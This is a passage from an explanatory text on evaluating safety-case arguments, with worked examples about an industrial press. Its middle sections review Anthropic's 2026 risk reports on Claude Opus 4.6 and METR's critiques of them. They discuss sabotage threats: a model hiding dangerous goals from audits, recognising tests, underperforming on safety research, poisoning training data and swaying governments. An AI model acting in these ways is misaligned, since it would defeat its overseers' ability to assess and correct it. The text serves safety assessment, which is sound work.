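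The same arithmetic explains why extra steps are costly. Reviewers seldom see the maker at work and usually have only an auditor's report. Suppose the auditor passes 99% of companies that followed the standard and 10% of those that did not, and looks at nothing else. The calculation runs as follows:

1. If the claim is true, the chance of a pass is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.901.
2. If the claim is false, it is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.634.
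3. The likelihood ratio of the audit report is 0.901 ÷ 0.634, or about 1.42.

The auditor is very good at telling who followed the standard, and even a perfect auditor would raise the ratio only to 1.5. Better audits are therefore mostly a waste of money unless someone strengthens the link between following the standard and having a safe press.

I. J. Good defined his "weight of evidence" as the logarithm of the ratio, so that the weights of independent items could be added. On that scale, it would take six independent items like the first in the table to outweigh one like the second. Six audits of the same maker would not be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, which divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum. It gives 0.2 for the first item, 0.82 for the second, and zero for evidence that is equally probable whether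 the claim is true or false.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to relevance. In their example, engineers want to show that a test oracle is sound, and their evidence is that it did well on the previous version of the system. The requirements have since changed "a little", and the old results contain no information about how the oracle handles the changed requirements. Without further evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby put the measure at zero and give the evidence no value. That seems too harsh. An oracle that was bad in general would probably have done badly on the previous version, so its success there is some evidence that it isn't bad in general, even though the old results have no value for the part that changed.

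The probabilities themselves are the contested part. Sometimes an experiment can supply one, as when the factory deliberately fits a badly worn brake lining to see whether the timing trial catches it. Records of past products could help in principle, but they would have to show how often unsafe products came from compliant companies, and people often don't know which products were unsafe. Otherwise, people have to rely on judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is often easier to judge how likely an observation is, given some state of the world, than how likely the claim is, given the observation.

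Even so, two competent people can disagree widely about the second probability, because a claim can be false in many ways. A timing trial will almost certainly reveal the problem if the belts take eight seconds to stop, but may well miss it if they take 1.05 seconds. The figure of 0.1 is an average over all such cases, and depends on which ones the reviewer thinks likely. Changing it to 0.05 doubles the ratio to 19.8, and changing it to 0.2 halves the ratio. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these judgements and prefer "low", "medium" and "high". The question is still useful in that form, since a reviewer who can easily imagine the same evidence turning up for an unsafe system has found an undercutting defeater.

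### Sixteen members of staff

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to judge whether its newest language model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do research on its own. The company's concern was that automated research might speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between nations, or might give a model with dangerous goals the means to pursue them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind was "very low". Set out in steps, the argument was roughly this:

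1. Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff, and reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.
2. So the model cannot do an entry-level researcher's job at Anthropic.
3. So it is not close to fully automating AI research.
4. So it is not close to fully automating research in other important fields, such as energy, robotics or cyberwarfare.
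5. So the risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low.

Only the first step reports an observation, and what Anthropic observed was opinion.

Anthropic turned to a survey because it could no longer use most of its automated tests to rule anything out. It explained in the system card, the document published with the model's release, that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of those tests. On a set of research tasks where a score below 0.6 would have shown that the model fell short of an entry-level researcher, it scored 0.612. On a task that involved speeding up low-level code, it achieved a 427-fold speedup. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. The company called its case for ruling out the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also argued that measuring a model's effect on real research could be more accurate than any fixed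 set of tasks. This argument has some merit, because a question about the actual job bears more closely on the claim than a score on an artificial exercise does. But asking people for a forecast is much less direct than watching the model attempt the job.

The first answers were less reassuring than the reported result. Eleven of the 16 respondents said that replacement was unlikely within three months, three said that it was likely with better tooling, and two said that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had said that it was likely or already possible, several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it then counted none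 of the 16 as saying that replacement was likely or already possible.

In May 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this.

METR's most telling objection was to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand. Sixteen such answers are therefore compatible with a risk that nobody would call very low. METR rightly treated the small sample as a minor issue by comparison, because 1,600 such answers would not have ruled out that risk either.

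METR also had doubts about how Anthropic had produced the answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start of the survey that it was a main input to a decision on ruling the capability in or out, and in the crucial table it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could not find out whether anyone who ticked "unlikely" had misread a threshold. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. METR's earlier trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. Anthropic disclosed that respondents were drawing partly on their use of versions before the final model, which made their answers less relevant.

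Anthropic's case for the survey was an argument about likelihood. Anthropic set no pass mark in advance, but expected that a model able to replace entry-level researchers would receive many positive answers across most or all parts of the company. If that is right, a capable model would rarely receive no positive answers out of 16. Neither Anthropic nor METR offered probabilities, but suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of this result is 0.1 for a capable model and 0.9 for a model that falls short. The likelihood ratio is then 9. METR's objections are all reasons to think that a capable model could have got the same result. If the wording, the selective follow-up and the respondents' poor calibration raise the 0.1 to 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.5, which makes the survey no better as evidence than the news that the maker of the press followed the standard. The five positive answers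 out of 16 in the first round make it hard to believe that the chance for a capable model was as low as 0.1.

### AI research as a proxy for all research

A proxy is something people measure in place of what they want to know about. Anthropic used AI research as its "early proxy" for research in every field, reasoning that it understood AI research best.

AI research works as a proxy for other dangerous research only if it is among the first dangerous kinds that a model can automate. If a model could automate some part of weapons research first, the proxy would give no warning. Anthropic's stated reason for the proxy is that it understands AI research well, which makes its measurements there more trustworthy but does not show that other fields will be automated later. METR thought the proxy was probably sound and asked for an explicit argument. That argument could rest on comparisons between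 models and human experts in several fields, trials of how much models help people in each field, or experts' experience of trying to automate their own work. METR did not investigate the question deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons.

Full automation was itself a stand-in for what Anthropic feared, very rapid progress. METR pointed out that a model could speed up AI progress enormously without full automation, by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing all the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Anthropic's own recommendations to the industry apply to models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but the report's argument addressed only full automation. When METR rated the report's main claims, it agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research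 and that the overall risk was very low, but it was "uncertain" whether the first claim was enough to establish the second.

### Why METR agreed anyway

METR relied on evidence from outside the report. Its own evaluations suggested that the model was not capable enough, and by then the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. The evidence from public use is fairly direct, because if the model could automate a whole field, one of its many users would probably have noticed, although a group working in secret might not have told anyone. Anthropic also gave METR some private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence presented in the report.

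Anthropic released the model before the months of public use, so that use could not have supported the decision to release it. The conclusion was probably true in February, but the published evidence for it was too weak. Soon after the release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing protections, but was alarmed that the company had relied on a staff survey. He added that every other developer's system was worse.

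METR wrote two versions of its review, the second allowing for two corrections it expected Anthropic to make. One correction was to the survey count. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers of "under 50%" and one missing, whereas Anthropic had reported none in 16. The other correction was to add the word "modest" to the report's description of the tooling improvements, to match the survey. These corrections make the report more accurate but don't make the evidence bear more directly on the claim. To make it more direct, METR recommended offering an answer such as "under 1%", or letting respondents write in any percentage, along with neutral wording, a larger sample and a record of how long each person had used the model. It also suggested tracking quantities that might change before full automation, such as the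 efficiency of training algorithms and spending on inputs to AI research.

The question was more pressing by August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for that month included an updated threshold for the automation of AI research, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was seeing signs of acceleration. METR (2026) reviewed the August report in November and again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

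For that second review, METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, the sort of evidence for which a survey is only a proxy. Other readers saw much less of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The public therefore has to make an inference that METR did not, from METR's word to the evidence behind it. METR made that inference easier to judge by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

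## Robustness: whether the conclusion survives a change in one premise

Robustness is how far evidence or premises can change before a conclusion no longer follows. For example, METR found the staff survey inadequate but still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, because it had other evidence.

Engineers use "robustness" in three senses. A result has margin if it beats the requirement instead of just meeting it. An analysis is conservative if it uses pessimistic inputs or methods, so the true value is probably better than the estimate. An argument tolerates the loss of a premise if the remaining premises still support its conclusion. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group defines robustness broadly enough to include all three, but gives examples only of margin and conservatism.

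### Thirty thousand tests or sixty thousand

Suppose software controls the brake on the press's flywheel, and the author claims with 95% confidence that the software fails on at most one demand in 10,000. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that such a claim usually means that software worse than the target would have no more than a 5% chance of passing the tests.

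If n tests would produce c failures on average, the chance of seeing none is about e^−c, which is 5% when c is 3.0. So after n tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3.0 ÷ n. The same reasoning gives upper bounds of 4.7 ÷ n after one failure and 6.3 ÷ n after two.

| Failures seen | Upper bound | With 30,000 tests | With 60,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
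| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 12,600 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 9,500 |

With 30,000 tests, the claim just holds if no test fails, and one failure overturns it. With 60,000 tests, it holds after one failure but narrowly falls short after two. The team would need about 63,000 tests for the claim to hold after two failures.

Margin also makes good software less likely to fail a test by chance. A program that fails once in 100,000 demands is ten times better than the target, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. It has only a 12% chance of failing more than once in 60,000. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an annex to IEC 61508 tabulates the number of failure-free demands needed, as guidance rather than a requirement. An author who runs exactly that number has no margin.

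The team should decide how many tests to run, and how many failures to allow, before it starts. Suppose it plans 30,000 tests but runs another 30,000 if one fails. Software that fails on average once in 10,000 demands would then pass 5.7% of the time, slightly more often than the claim allows.

After a failure, developers of safety-critical software usually have to fix the fault. Littlewood and Wright, in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), found that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the earlier tests and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), reproduce some of their figures. An assessor who initially treats every failure rate as equally likely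 needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. If one demand fails and stays in the record, the assessor needs 9,229 in total. Restarting the count always takes fewer demands. If the failure came on demand 1,000, for example, the team could stop after 5,602.

Most fixes probably improve the software, so the cautious rule will often require more testing than necessary. But a fix can introduce a new fault, and the team has just learned that its earlier checks missed an existing one.

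### What the count takes for granted

The figures for 30,000 and 60,000 tests depend on several assumptions. Testers must recognise every failure, the software must stay the same throughout, and each test must have the same chance of failing, whatever happened in the test before. The tests must also be a random sample in which each kind of demand is as likely as it is in service. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) sets this same sampling condition for its own methods.

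Salako and Zhao study what happens when the last assumption is wrong. In their model, λ is the chance that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. If λ is a half, failures come in clumps of two on average, so there are about half as many clumps for the tests to encounter. Software that fails once in 10,000 demands would then have a 22% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure, and the author's confidence would drop from 95% to 78%. Sixty thousand failure-free tests would bring it back to 95%. The extra tests therefore protect the claim against a moderate error in this assumption as well as against an unlucky failure.

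They give no protection against an extreme error. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, and the software has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that outcomes cluster in some way and takes the most pessimistic view consistent with that. As failure-free tests accumulate, this assessor's confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes increasingly suggests that the tests are all alike.

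### When a narrow pass is more persuasive

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests that a pessimistic assessment that only just meets a requirement may be more persuasive than an optimistic one with more room to spare. For example, suppose the factory fits the press with a stronger brake, with a holding torque of 650 newton metres. The flywheel needs 450 newton metre seconds to stop. An optimistic engineer assumes the brake keeps its full holding torque while sliding, divides 450 by 650 and gets 0.69 seconds, well inside the limit of one second. A pessimistic engineer assumes the brake loses 30% of its grip when sliding, and gets 0.99 seconds.

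Both engineers are describing the same brake, but the pessimistic result is more useful because it still supports the claim if the brake slides as badly as anyone expects. The optimistic result leaves 0.31 seconds to spare, but a reviewer can't tell whether that is enough without calculating how much time the brake might lose by sliding, which the pessimistic engineer has already done.

This advice only works if the analysis really is pessimistic, and an analysis can be pessimistic about one claim and optimistic about another. Suppose the author also claims that a sudden stop will not crack the flywheel's shaft. A weaker grip puts less strain on the shaft, so assuming a weak grip, which was cautious for stopping time, is optimistic for this claim. Salako and Muhammad make the same point about statistical analyses, where conservatism is "relative, not absolute". Which starting beliefs are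 cautious depends on the claim, the statistical model and what the testers have observed. When an analysis is described as conservative, a reviewer should check each input to see which direction is dangerous for the claim being made.

Salako and Muhammad also distinguish conservatism from robustness in the statistical sense. A robustness analysis measures the gap between the highest and lowest answers that the plausible inputs allow, while a conservative analysis checks only whether the worst answer is acceptable. The brake estimate does poorly on robustness because it could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.99 seconds, but even the worst answer satisfies the claim, which requires only a time under one second.

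Weaker assumptions can greatly increase the amount of testing an argument requires. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the assessor who needed 4,602 failure-free demands began with a complete set of beliefs about the failure rate. If the assessor instead commits only to the probability that the rate lies in each of three ranges, and assumes the worst within them, the requirement can rise to 46,861. With only two ranges, one failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero, however many successes the testers also see. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, because it correctly reflects how little the assessor was willing to assume. Their logic is right, but one failure would give excellent software the same result as bad software, so the result doesn't help a reviewer choose between them.

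### Removing premises one at a time

Margin and conservatism apply to quantities. To find out whether an argument can lose a premise altogether, a reviewer can work through it as follows:

1. List everything the top claim depends on, including assumptions, context and inference steps as well as sub-claims and evidence.
2. Remove one item, treating it as unknown and not as false. If it is a quantity, change it to the worst credible value instead.
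3. Ask whether the claim directly above still follows from what is left. If it does, the damage stops there.
4. If it does not, treat that claim as unknown too, and ask the same question one level up.
5. If the damage reaches the top claim, add the item to a list of load-bearing premises. For a quantity, note the value at which the claim fails.
6. Put the item back and remove the next one.

Treating a premise as unknown keeps the result in proportion, since a claim that loses its support is not thereby false.

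Some results for the press might look like this:

| Change | Effect on the claim above | Top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the inspection report on the cage | Nothing else supports it | Fails |
| Remove the fault tree for unintended closing | The tests still support it | Survives, with less confidence |
| Remove the description of the controls | The fault tree and the tests both lose their basis | Fails |
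| Assume 30% less grip from the stronger brake | The belts still stop within a second | Survives |
| Remove the claim that the hazard list is complete | "All hazards" no longer follows | Fails |

### Why every linked premise is load-bearing

The three hazard claims about the press are linked, so removing any of them breaks the step. Every premise of a linked argument therefore fails the test, as does every premise of a deductive step with no surplus premises. An author who follows Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to make each step as deductive as possible will produce a long list of premises that fail the test, and a good argument may have as many of them as a bad one.

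The list of premises is still accurate, but the reviewer needs to rank it, putting first the premises most likely to be wrong and those with the least margin. An author can't make a linked step tolerate a failed premise without changing the step's structure, but can strengthen the support for its premises with a second argument leg or with margin in the evidence.

Extra support reduces doubt about the conclusion most when it goes to the weakest premise. Suppose the doubts about three linked premises are 1%, 1% and 10%, so the conclusion has at most 12% doubt. A second, independent argument for the weakest premise, with 10% doubt, would reduce the doubt about that premise to 1% and the total to 3%. An equally good argument for one of the strong premises would reduce the total only to 11.1%. Authors may be tempted to add support to a strong premise anyway, because evidence is often easiest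 to find where there is already plenty.

### Premises that fail together

Removing one premise at a time can miss a serious weakness. Suppose engineers measure the stronger brake's sliding torque at 500 newton metres, so the belts stop in 0.90 seconds. If the factory runs the press 8% faster, they stop in 0.97 seconds. If the lining wears and the torque drops by 8%, they stop in 0.98 seconds. The claim is still true after either change alone, but if both happen, stopping takes 1.06 seconds and the claim is false. The two changes may well happen together, because a faster flywheel puts more heat into the lining at every stop and wears it out sooner.

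Testing every combination of premises is impractical, since an argument with 40 premises has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A reviewer can instead look for events that would change several premises at once, such as a faster production schedule or a new supplier of linings, and remove all the affected premises together. Argument legs that share an assumption also need to be removed together.

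### When the system changes after approval

A premise can also become false after approval. If nothing else changes, the claim about the belts remains true up to a flywheel speed of 33.3 radians a second, 11% above the present speed. The author can write this limit into the safety case, so that anyone planning to speed up the press knows the speed above which the argument no longer applies.

Conservatism is much less useful here than margin. Before anyone measured the sliding torque, the pessimistic calculation gave 0.99 seconds, which allows a speed increase of only about 1%. The pessimistic assumptions allowed for what the engineers did not know about the brake, but left almost no room for later changes. Measuring the torque removed that uncertainty, so the allowance made for it became margin.

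Almost any change to software can invalidate its safety case, because the tests were run on the old version. The developers then have to repeat the tests or argue that the change could not affect the results. This problem is severe for AI developers, because they release new models every few months and small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

### Thirteen load-bearing claims

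Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, concludes that the risk of sabotage is "very low but not negligible" and lists conditions that would put its own argument in doubt. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model with access to an organisation's systems tampering with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, whether or not anyone has instructed it to.

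Anthropic says that the argument does not automatically extend to similar later models, because it depends partly on the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its developers intend, and this is very sensitive to the last stages of training. It lists 13 load-bearing claims, each with an example of something that would undermine it. Five of them are:

| Load-bearing claim | What could undermine it |
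|---|---|
| Any widely used new model has had an alignment audit | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model, even inside the company |
| The audit methods can identify dangerous goals | A study in which a deliberately misaligned model gets past all of them |
| Many forms of monitoring show how the model behaves | Use in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible evidence of such reliance on any language model, where Claude is also in use |
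| Progress is gradual | Five times as much reinforcement learning as in the previous model |

Listing these conditions is unusually useful in a safety case, because readers learn in advance what would make the author reconsider. Some are specific enough for Anthropic to check without much argument, such as the number of staff or the amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The condition about governments is useful because it is broader than the claim it protects, so it could give a warning before any government relies on Claude itself. But Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere in the report that it has limited visibility into government use, so it might not find out if this condition were met.

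Anthropic says the conditions undermine a claim in the absence of further investigation and evidence, so they do not automatically withdraw the case, and a new audit could restore the claim. The company also expects to renew its broader *Risk Report*, which covers all its models, every three to six months. A fixed renewal date is a sensible addition to the conditions because it does not depend on anybody noticing that a premise has failed.

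A list of the premises an argument depends on can have gaps, just as a list of hazards can. METR reviewed the sabotage report and thought its list was missing the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that gives the model more opportunity for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. One of the report's eight routes to catastrophe is sabotage of research at other AI developers, whose safeguards might be less thorough. If another developer began to use Claude heavily, the argument about that route would be much weaker, even if none of the 13 listed claims had changed.

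METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that an earlier report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also claimed to cover future models within a stated scope. A complete list matters more for such a claim than for a claim about one model, because nobody has examined the future models and only the list can show which of them the argument covers.

### Grading objections by their effect on the conclusion

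METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) exists in two versions, one for the draft that Anthropic shared on 11 February and one for its revision of 3 March. In both, METR graded each objection by what it would do to the report's main conclusion:

- a minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion;
- a significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim or sub-claim, but does not affect the conclusion;
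- a critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion.

METR found no critical issues. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, while judging that several sub-claims were weak.

These grades measure robustness more than the quality of individual claims. A badly supported claim gets a low severity grade if nothing important depends on it. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same test when they ask whether any credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Judging issues this way helps the author see what to fix first, and stops a long list of small complaints from looking like a refutation. However, METR defined the grades for individual issues, so the scheme has no grade for several significant issues that would be critical in combination.

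Four general claims support Anthropic's conclusion, and METR's March review rated them as follows:

| Anthropic's claim | Strength of the reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models trained in this way are unlikely to have dangerous goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| 2. An alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
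| 4. Limits on the model's abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

METR was uncertain about the third claim partly because it expected the model to recognise some of the test scenarios as artificial, which would make good behaviour in them weaker evidence. METR and outside testers had also seen misbehaviour that the assessment missed. None of it was severe, but it suggested that the assessment might have missed other things.

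The argument keeps some support for its conclusion even if its third claim fails. The second claim would lose most of its value, because finding no dangerous goals means little if the model could have hidden them. The first claim would still stand, because it relies on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trains them. The fourth is separate, because it concerns what the model could do if it did have dangerous goals. Anthropic writes that none of the first three claims is enough by itself to rule out such goals, but that together they make them very unlikely.

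The change between METR's two reviews is a small test of this structure. In February, METR had also found a significant issue with the first claim, which it "mostly" agreed with at the time. The claim treated reinforcement learning as the main source of dangerous goals, although other stages of training could produce them too. After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed this issue, another significant one and six minor ones, but its verdict on the overall risk did not change.

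### How independent the lines of defence are

Anthropic's third and fourth claims both depend on limits to the model's abilities. The third claim, that the model could not hide its goals, rests partly on the model being unreliable on complex tasks. If the model is much more capable than Anthropic's measurements suggest, both claims become weaker.

Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a model trained in this way has a 5% chance of having dangerous goals, the assessment catches 90% of such models, and one that gets through has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The overall risk is then about 0.01%. If the assessment catches none of them, the risk is 0.1%. If the model is also capable enough to raise the 2% to 20%, the risk is 1%, a hundred times the original figure.

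One of METR's two main objections was that Anthropic had very little evidence to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The main evidence was the survey of 16 staff that METR examined again in May. METR graded Anthropic's wording of the survey result as only a minor issue. The weak evidence for a limit is much closer to the real weakness, because a wrong limit would affect more than one claim.

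The arguments about the eight routes to catastrophe also share evidence. METR found significant issues with the arguments about three routes: subtle underperformance on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and influencing decisions in major governments. In each case, Anthropic relied on the alignment assessment to show that the model had no inclination to do these things. This is one fault rather than three, and a reader who removes the routes one at a time will miss that it affects all three.

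METR (2026) also relied on the public having used the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new signs of capability, and would have been less confident in its verdict otherwise. This evidence is valuable additional support because it doesn't depend on the alignment assessment, but it is better at ruling out frequent or obvious misbehaviour than slow and subtle harm. Anthropic accepts that good behaviour in use would not be enough to clear a model that was careful to avoid being caught.

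The conclusion's margin is hard to judge because neither organisation put a number on "very low but not negligible". A reader could apply those words to a risk of 0.01% or of 0.1%, so the conclusion might survive a tenfold increase in risk simply because it is vague. METR raised a similar but minor issue with the alignment assessment, which was that Anthropic never said even roughly how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would have counted as a sign of dangerous goals.

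## Whether the judgements can be combined into one measure of confidence

METR rated Anthropic's four main claims separately and then gave one verdict on the conclusion, but it stated no rule for getting from the ratings to the verdict. Another reviewer could accept every rating and still reach a different verdict. A rule that turned the ratings into one figure would prevent that, and would also help managers decide when to stop collecting evidence. Rushby (2017) gives another reason for wanting a single measure, which is that safety standards require less work on less dangerous systems. For example, DO-178C has 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software and only 26 for the less critical Level D. If meeting all 71 makes an argument compelling, regulators need some idea of how much confidence they lose by dropping 45.

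A useful measure would fall sharply when a necessary premise failed, and rise very little when new evidence repeated existing evidence. It would stay the same if the author redrew the argument without changing its content, and competent assessors would get similar results from it. Most importantly, arguments with high scores would have to be right more often than arguments with low scores.

### Criteria that affect one another

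The simplest measure would be a sum of marks for coverage, independence, directness and so on. Menon, Hawkins and McDermid (2009) describe interactions between these factors that make such a sum unreliable. A second item of evidence for the same claim adds little unless it is independent of the first. Evidence that is both untrustworthy and dependent is worse than either fault alone would suggest.

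Suppose two argument legs each rely on a drawing, and one drawing in five is wrong. Both legs rest on a mistake 4% of the time if they use separate drawings and 20% of the time if they share one, a difference of 16 percentage points. If only one drawing in a hundred is wrong, the difference is about one point. The right penalty for dependence therefore varies with how trustworthy the drawings are, and a scheme that gives a fixed number of marks for dependence and another for trustworthiness can't reflect this.

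Reviewers can also count one merit twice. If an outside firm tests the press, a reviewer may credit that fact once as independence, because the testers are not the maker's engineers, and again as trustworthiness, because they have no stake in the result.

### Four methods on one press argument

More elaborate methods are meant to deal with these problems. We can compare them on the claim that the press will not close unintentionally unless a component fails. A fault tree and a set of tests each support the claim, and both rely on Issue 3 of the controls description.

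**Bayesian networks.** The assessor supplies the probabilities for a network like the one Littlewood and Wright used. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the description is right and, before seeing the evidence, 50% sure of the claim. The assessor also estimates how often each leg would give a favourable result:

| | Description right | Description wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 95% | 90% |
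| Claim false | 10% | 90% |

The calculation is then:

1. If the claim is true, the chance that both legs are favourable is 0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.893.
2. If the claim is false, it is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.090.
3. Confidence in the claim is 0.893 ÷ (0.893 + 0.090), or 90.8%.

One leg alone would give 84%, and two legs with separate descriptions, each 90% likely to be right, would give 96.5%. The network handles the shared description correctly, but only because the assessor knew to include it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no program can derive such a network from the safety argument, because the argument does not record these dependencies. Even this small example needs ten probabilities, although several are equal here.

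**Belief functions.** Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor separate "I think this is false" from "I don't know". Each item of evidence gets a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty that add up to one. Suppose the assessor gives the fault tree 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the tests 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Dempster's rule combines them as follows:

1. Add the cases where at least one item supports the claim and neither opposes it: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.
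2. Add the cases where the items contradict each other: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19.
3. Discard the contradictions by dividing 0.66 by 0.81, which gives a belief of 0.815.

Disbelief comes to 0.111 and uncertainty to 0.074. The rule assumes the two items are independent, so it gives the same result whether or not both legs used Issue 3.

**Counts of eliminated doubts.** In eliminative argumentation, the team lists its doubts and counts those it has eliminated. Suppose it has four: the description may be wrong, the fault tree may omit a cause, the test conditions may have been unrealistic, and the testers may have run the wrong software. If it has eliminated the last three, its score is 3|4. But the first doubt affects both legs of the argument, and a team that listed it under each leg would score 3|5 for the same press.

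In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only after the argument has passed a logical check and the team has dealt with its defeaters. For the press, the premises would include a sideclaim that the description is right, so a doubt about Issue 3 would halt the assessment until an engineer resolved it. The rule for combining the probabilities depends on the type of support.

The rule for combining argument legs is to multiply the doubts. Sub-claims that each cover a different part of the parent claim are combined by a weighted average of the confidence in each. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the concern is about one hazard alone, 30% about another alone, and 10% about everything else. Confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. If the assessors are 99% sure that the division is sound, multiplying by 0.99 gives a final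 figure of 89.6%.

This average makes sense if 80% means that the team has removed 80% of its original concern about that part. If it means an 80% chance that the part is safe, the chance that all three are safe can't be more than 80%, so it can't be 90.5%.

Assessors must also judge the residual doubts. Some are too trivial to matter in any number, while others are tolerable only in small numbers. For example, if a code-checking tool produces warnings that a person has to review, ten might be acceptable but not a hundred. The team can leave tolerable doubts out of the calculation or attach a probability to each.

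### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods from 15 papers in a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then altered it to create an extreme case. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that bad results could not be blamed on misuse of the method. Nine methods produced implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example and one had an unsuitable example.

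One case used a belief-function method by Ayoub and colleagues. Graydon and Holloway expanded its example from two hazards to 21. A mathematical proof supports the claim that each of the first 20 hazards is eliminated, with a belief of 0.8. A fault tree and tests support the claim about the last hazard, with the same figures as in the press example. The method averages the 21 claims with equal weights.

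Graydon and Holloway then supposed that one proof was worthless because somebody had entered the wrong premises. In a separate version, they supposed that all the proofs were sound but that operating records showed the last hazard occurring far more often than the argument allowed.

| Version | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence sound | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| One proof worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
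| Records contradict the last claim | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Each claim contributes only one twenty-first of the total, so losing a whole proof lowers belief by less than 0.04. Ayoub and colleagues did not set an exact pass mark, but they rejected one argument because its uncertainty was very high relative to belief. All three versions would pass that test, including the one whose records show that the top claim is false.

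The result also depends on how the author divides up the hazards. If the author merges 19 of the soundly proved hazards into one, the worthless proof counts for a third of the average and belief falls to 0.555, although the system and evidence are the same. (Graydon and Holloway printed a much lower figure because they divided by 21 instead of three. At 0.555 the argument would probably still pass, so this example is weaker than they thought.)

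Coverage had almost no effect on the result of a Bayesian method by Zhao and colleagues. The method gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85% sure that the hazard list was complete. Cutting that 85% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only to 86.4%.

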